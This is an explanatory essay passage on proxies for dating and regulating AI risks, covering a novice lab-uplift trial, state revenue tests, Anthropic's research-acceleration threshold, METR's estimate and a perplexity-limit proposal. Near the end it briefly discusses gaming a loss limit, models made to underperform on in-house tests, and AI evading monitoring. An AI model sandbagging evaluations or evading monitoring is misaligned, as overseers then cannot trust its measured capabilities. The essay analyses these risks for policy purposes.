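The same experts gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was 1.5% if AI had reached the milestone, and 0.4% if AI had reached it but companies screened orders for synthetic DNA and AI developers protected their models against misuse.

Taken literally, these answers mean that the risk had already risen fivefold in 2025, except for whatever increase the safeguards prevented. But experts who expected an AI to pass this test in the 2030s may have imagined one with many other abilities that o3 lacked. Their risk estimate may still be right despite the wrong date, or the risk may depend on a different milestone. Deciding between these explanations requires evidence about what people can do in a laboratory with an AI's help.

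### Novices in the laboratory

Active Site, a research organisation, collected such evidence in a randomised trial between June and August 2025 and published the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The researchers assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with language models and the internet or with the internet alone. They all attempted five laboratory tasks that together resembled a virology project. The researchers registered the design in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

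| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The trial did not find that AI helped people complete the whole sequence. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference for growing cells came close. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also seemed to get further through the tasks they didn't finish.

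The trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The percentages in the first row correspond to only four people out of 77 and five out of 76, and a rough calculation gives a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio between the groups' success rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as Active Site had.

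Results were very different for work on paper. In another study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered difficult biological questions at a computer. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.6 to 6.9). The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so people failed to get full value from the AI even on tasks that required no lab equipment.

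A large gain in knowledge can produce a small gain in laboratory success. Suppose a novice succeeds only by both understanding what to do and carrying it out correctly. In a hypothetical case where novices using the internet alone have a 50% chance of understanding and a 10% chance of correct execution, 5% succeed. If AI raises the chance of understanding to 90%, 9% succeed. Even perfect advice could at most double the original rate, to 10%, unless it also improved novices' hands-on skill.

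A knowledge test doesn't measure whether someone has the manual skill for lab work. A forecaster who used the virology test as her threshold would have concluded that the danger from novices began in April 2025, but Active Site's trial that summer gives little support for that date. The date would be less misleading for trained biologists, who already have the manual skill and may lack only specialist knowledge, but the trial didn't include them.

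Forecasters make the opposite error if they assume that AI can only affect work done remotely. In the simple model, AI nearly doubles the success rate without any robot, because a person does the physical work. A forecaster who waits for capable robots before expecting this increase could be years too late.

### Which way each proxy errs

| Proxy | What she wants to date | Likely error | What direct measurement adds |
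|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue or employment | Any rare dangerous skill | Too late | Results for unreleased models |
| Software time horizon | Skill at hacking | Small error in growth, unknown error in level | Whether a model can complete a whole attack |
| Open-weight lag on a general index | Hacking skill of downloadable models | About three months too early | The effect of filtered training data |
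| Simulated network without defenders | Harm to well-defended companies | Too early | The effect of active defences, once ranges include them |
| Virology knowledge test | Danger from novices | Too early | How much advice improves laboratory work |
| Remote-work share | AI-assisted laboratory work | Too late | How far a person on site gets with AI help |

Direct measurement is much easier in cybersecurity than in biology. AISI can run a new model through a simulated network in hours for about $50, and repeat the test with each release. Active Site needed a laboratory, 153 volunteers and a summer, and the models it tested were out of date by the time it published its results. The models of December 2026 are about a year and a half newer than those it tested, so the trial can't show how much they would help a novice. Given the recent pace of progress, the effect could be quite different.

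A single trial also measures capability at only one point in time, so forecasters can't use it to estimate a growth rate or predict a date. Researchers could estimate the growth rate by repeating the same tasks with newer models, and they would learn more from measuring how far each person gets than from counting the few who finish. Between trials, they could give every new model the less expensive knowledge tests. After two or three trials, they could estimate how much a given rise in test scores improves results in the lab. Forecasters need that estimate to predict a date from test scores.

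## Proxies written into laws and company safety policies

When a legislature or an AI company writes a proxy into a rule, the proxy determines which developers have to follow the rule and when safeguards begin. A forecaster who chooses a poor proxy gets a wrong date, but she can revise it next month.

### Revenue tests in state law

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers companies that develop the most advanced AI models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), they will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same revenue threshold but allows 15 days for incident reports. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the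 start of 2027, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

California uses both a revenue test and a computing test. The full set of duties applies only to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A developer that meets only the computing test has lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents.

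California's law classifies developers by their revenue in the previous year, which makes a difference when revenue grows tenfold in a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $87 million in January 2024 to $1 billion that December. If it grew steadily, the company took in roughly $400 million over the year. Had the law been in force in 2025, Anthropic would have counted as a small developer until the end of that year, when its annualised revenue was $9 billion.

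A developer that gives away its model weights can stay below the revenue threshold for much longer. Suppose a lab spends $2 billion of investors' money on training a leading model, lets anyone download it and earns $50 million from support contracts. The lab would avoid the full duties, however dangerous the model was. Meta would not avoid them by giving models away, because its advertising revenue counts too.

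The test also misses a lab that has never sold anything and keeps its strongest model in-house. An established company can't avoid the test by keeping a model in-house, because the test applies to the company and not to each model. But a new company with rich investors might use a powerful model to speed up its own research for a year or more before it has a customer, and the test wouldn't cover it during that time.

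The case for the revenue test is that it is easy to apply and usually right. Companies already report revenue to tax authorities and investors, so a regulator can check it without knowing anything about AI. A start-up with ten employees can't afford a compliance department, and usually can't afford to train a leading model either. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work. The exact threshold hardly matters for today's leading companies, since $500 million is less than 1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue.

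The computing test would cover both kinds of lab, but it will cover fewer models as training becomes more efficient. Anthropic's policy gives an example in which algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer two years from now could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations by using about 1.1 × 10²⁵, far below the limit.

### From a junior researcher to a rate of progress

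Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research, and Anthropic has changed the proxy for this threshold several times:

| Version | In effect from | What meets the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Lower level: AI can do all the work of an "entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at Anthropic. Higher level: one year brings two years' worth of progress at the 2018–2024 rate, observed or projected |
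| 3.0 | February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | The same, clarified to mean overall AI progress and not researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation |

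Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) already included the doubling test, as a higher level than the junior researcher test. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) kept only the doubling test.

The researcher test had become hard to apply. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could rule out both levels by showing that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. This task-length proxy stopped being useful once models could do such tasks. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet the researcher test, but reported that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it wanted.

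Anthropic's risk report that month relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, the way Anthropic framed it and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but mainly because of evidence from outside the report.

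The safeguards changed along with the threshold. Under version 2.2, reaching the higher level would have required Anthropic to protect its models against theft by governments. Anthropic now recommends roughly that level of security for the whole industry, but does not commit to following the recommendation alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that at this threshold the company commits to pursue the relevant goals in its public Frontier Safety Roadmap. These include ambitious security research and logging all critical AI development, then using AI to search the logs for signs of trouble. The plan does not require Anthropic to pause.

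### What doubling means

Doubling the rate of progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which makes a ninefold gain in "effective" computing power. A year at twice that rate would need two such gains, or an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of improvement in one. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so tripling the pace of improvement takes nine (3²) times as much labour. Her own range is four to nine times at the start and perhaps ten by now, because good ideas get harder to find.

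In the same model, AI that doubled researchers' productivity would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of only 1.4 (the square root of two). Effective computing power would grow about 14-fold in a year instead of ninefold, so overall progress would be about 21% faster. Version 3.0 could be read either way, and the two readings would have put the trigger at very different dates.

### METR's measurement

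In November, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The public form of this finding relies on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which exists because no single benchmark covers several years of progress. Weak models fail nearly everything on a new test, and strong models solve nearly everything on an old one.

The index links tests through models that took more than one of them. Suppose model A scores 73% on an old test and model B scores 88%. On the S-shaped curve behind the index, with its slope set to 1, A is one unit above the old test's difficulty and B is two units above it. If B scores 27% on a new test, that test's difficulty is one unit above B and two units above A. The index implies that A would score about 12% on the new test, although A never took it. A third model that took only the new test can now be placed on the same scale.

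This works as long as enough models connect the tests. A page of online notes titled *Epoch AI* describes Anthropic's internal version of the index, AECI, which uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of these benchmarks are internal and few results connect them to the public ones, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. They estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Estimates from other reasonable analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR thinks Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low,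 or that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

The estimate also depends on models that outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the previous estimate was about 1.7 and that newer models, including internal ones, raised it to 1.9. Someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace.

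To meet Anthropic's threshold, the doubling must also plausibly result from automated research, and the public evidence for that is thinner. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but Anthropic redacted the reasons. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may instead have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier. OpenAI's scores on the public index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025.

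This fits the lower figure for all developers, and the public data don't rule it out. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in computing power is not the explanation. Better use of reinforcement learning could still be. But the policy requires only that automation be a *plausible* cause of much of the doubling, so Anthropic could meet its threshold even if nostalgebraist is right.

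### A trigger at exactly two

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, however, the company called it "plausible" that the factor was above two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by 15 July.

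Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Even with METR's later estimate of 1.9, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is between 37% and 56%, based on a rough calculation from the confidence interval. That range doesn't account for the choice of analysis, which affects the estimate more than random error does.

A company could avoid this problem by writing a probability into the rule, such as the 10% that the power company used in the earlier example. With error bars as wide as METR's, the chance that progress has doubled reaches 10% when the central estimate is about 1.6, so the earlier estimate of 1.7 would have triggered the safeguards. This rule would cause more false alarms, which is acceptable only if the safeguards are a small burden compared with the harm from starting them late.

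### Expected instead of observed progress

An index also takes time to show a change. Suppose scores normally rise by 10 points a year and the pace then doubles. After three months, the best model is only 2.5 points above the old trend. That is about the size of the error on a single score. For example, Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro 154 points, with an interval of 151.5 to 158.4. After nine months the gap is 7.5 points and much easier to detect, but the research sped up at least that long ago, and earlier if the models took time to train.

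*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its general pace of progress and the future models it expected rather than on what it had seen current models do.

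A day before that filing, Anthropic reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. This is compatible with the filing, which was about where the company's research is heading rather than about a single model.

Acting on expectations is sensible when measurements arrive late, but outsiders can't check this forecast as they could, in principle, check an observed trend. Anthropic has not explained which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects, and it redacted its forecasts of future models' scores from METR's report. A company that wanted to *avoid* its threshold could use the same freedom to forecast slower progress. Publishing the forecast after a delay of, say, a year would let others check its accuracy without helping competitors much.

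### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a much stricter kind of rule that would use a different proxy. Developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. The model reads a passage it has not seen and gives a probability for each next token. If it gives the correct token a probability of 1/8 every time, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight options. At 1/4, the perplexity is 4. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called the loss. A lower loss means better prediction.

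There is a reasonable case for setting limits on loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that a limit on loss is better than a limit on computing power, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. A more efficient training method lowers the loss even with the same amount of computing power.

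Kaplan's main objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists these examples:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly the same loss as one another, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.

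OpenAI's figures show the same gap over a longer period. Mowshowitz points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's loss might have allowed every model in between except the larger GPT-4.5. It might therefore have allowed GPT-5, whose time horizon on METR's revised tasks was 59 times as long as GPT-4's. The proposal would have more effect now, because the loss has been falling quickly again since GPT-5.3.

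The figures are also hard to compare. Developers divide text into tokens differently, train on different data and run their own measurement code. Kaplan therefore thinks outsiders should compare only the slopes of two companies' curves, not their levels. OpenAI changed how it divides text after GPT-4, and acknowledges that it had little unseen text to test on.

### How a rule weakens its proxy

Loss predicted capability fairly well when developers cared about it only as a research tool. A limit based on loss would give them another reason to care about it. Economists use the term Goodhart's law for the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people are rewarded or punished according to it.

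Suppose a developer gains six points a year on a capability index from better pretraining and four from reinforcement learning. Loss tracks the total well because both kinds of work grow together. Regulators then prohibit the developer from lowering its loss any further. The developer moves its pretraining researchers and chips to reinforcement learning, where they are less productive, and now gains eight points a year, all from reinforcement learning. Its models improve only 20% more slowly, even though its loss has stopped changing.

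Nobody in this example has cheated or misreported anything. Kaplan warns that such a shift could even make AI more dangerous, since developers would rely more on reinforcement learning. California's computing test doesn't have this gap, because it counts operations spent on reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10²⁶.

A developer could also change the measured loss without changing the model much. Kaplan notes that the choice of training data and the format of the test text both affect the loss. Companies want their models to look better on the benchmarks they advertise, which takes at least some effort, but a limit gives them a reason to make their models look worse. They can do that easily by leaving out training text that resembles the test or choosing a test format the model handles badly.

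A proxy weakens faster when developers have more to lose from the rule that uses it. A developer could keep its revenue under $500 million by turning customers away, but it would lose far more in sales than it would spend on publishing a safety framework, so the revenue test should remain reliable. Anthropic also loses fairly little by crossing its research threshold, because the consequences are mostly plans it had already announced, which may be one reason it was willing to declare the threshold met. A binding limit on perplexity could make a developer lose its lead over its rivals, so it would create the strongest incentive to game the measure.

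Kaplan's objections are strongest against a limit on loss alone, which is not quite what Pachocki proposed. Anthropic wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Using several measures would help reveal a switch from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which would leave a developer's loss steady but raise its score on a capability index. The developer could still make its models underperform on every test it runs itself. Outside testers with their own unpublished text and tasks would make that harder, but even METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models.
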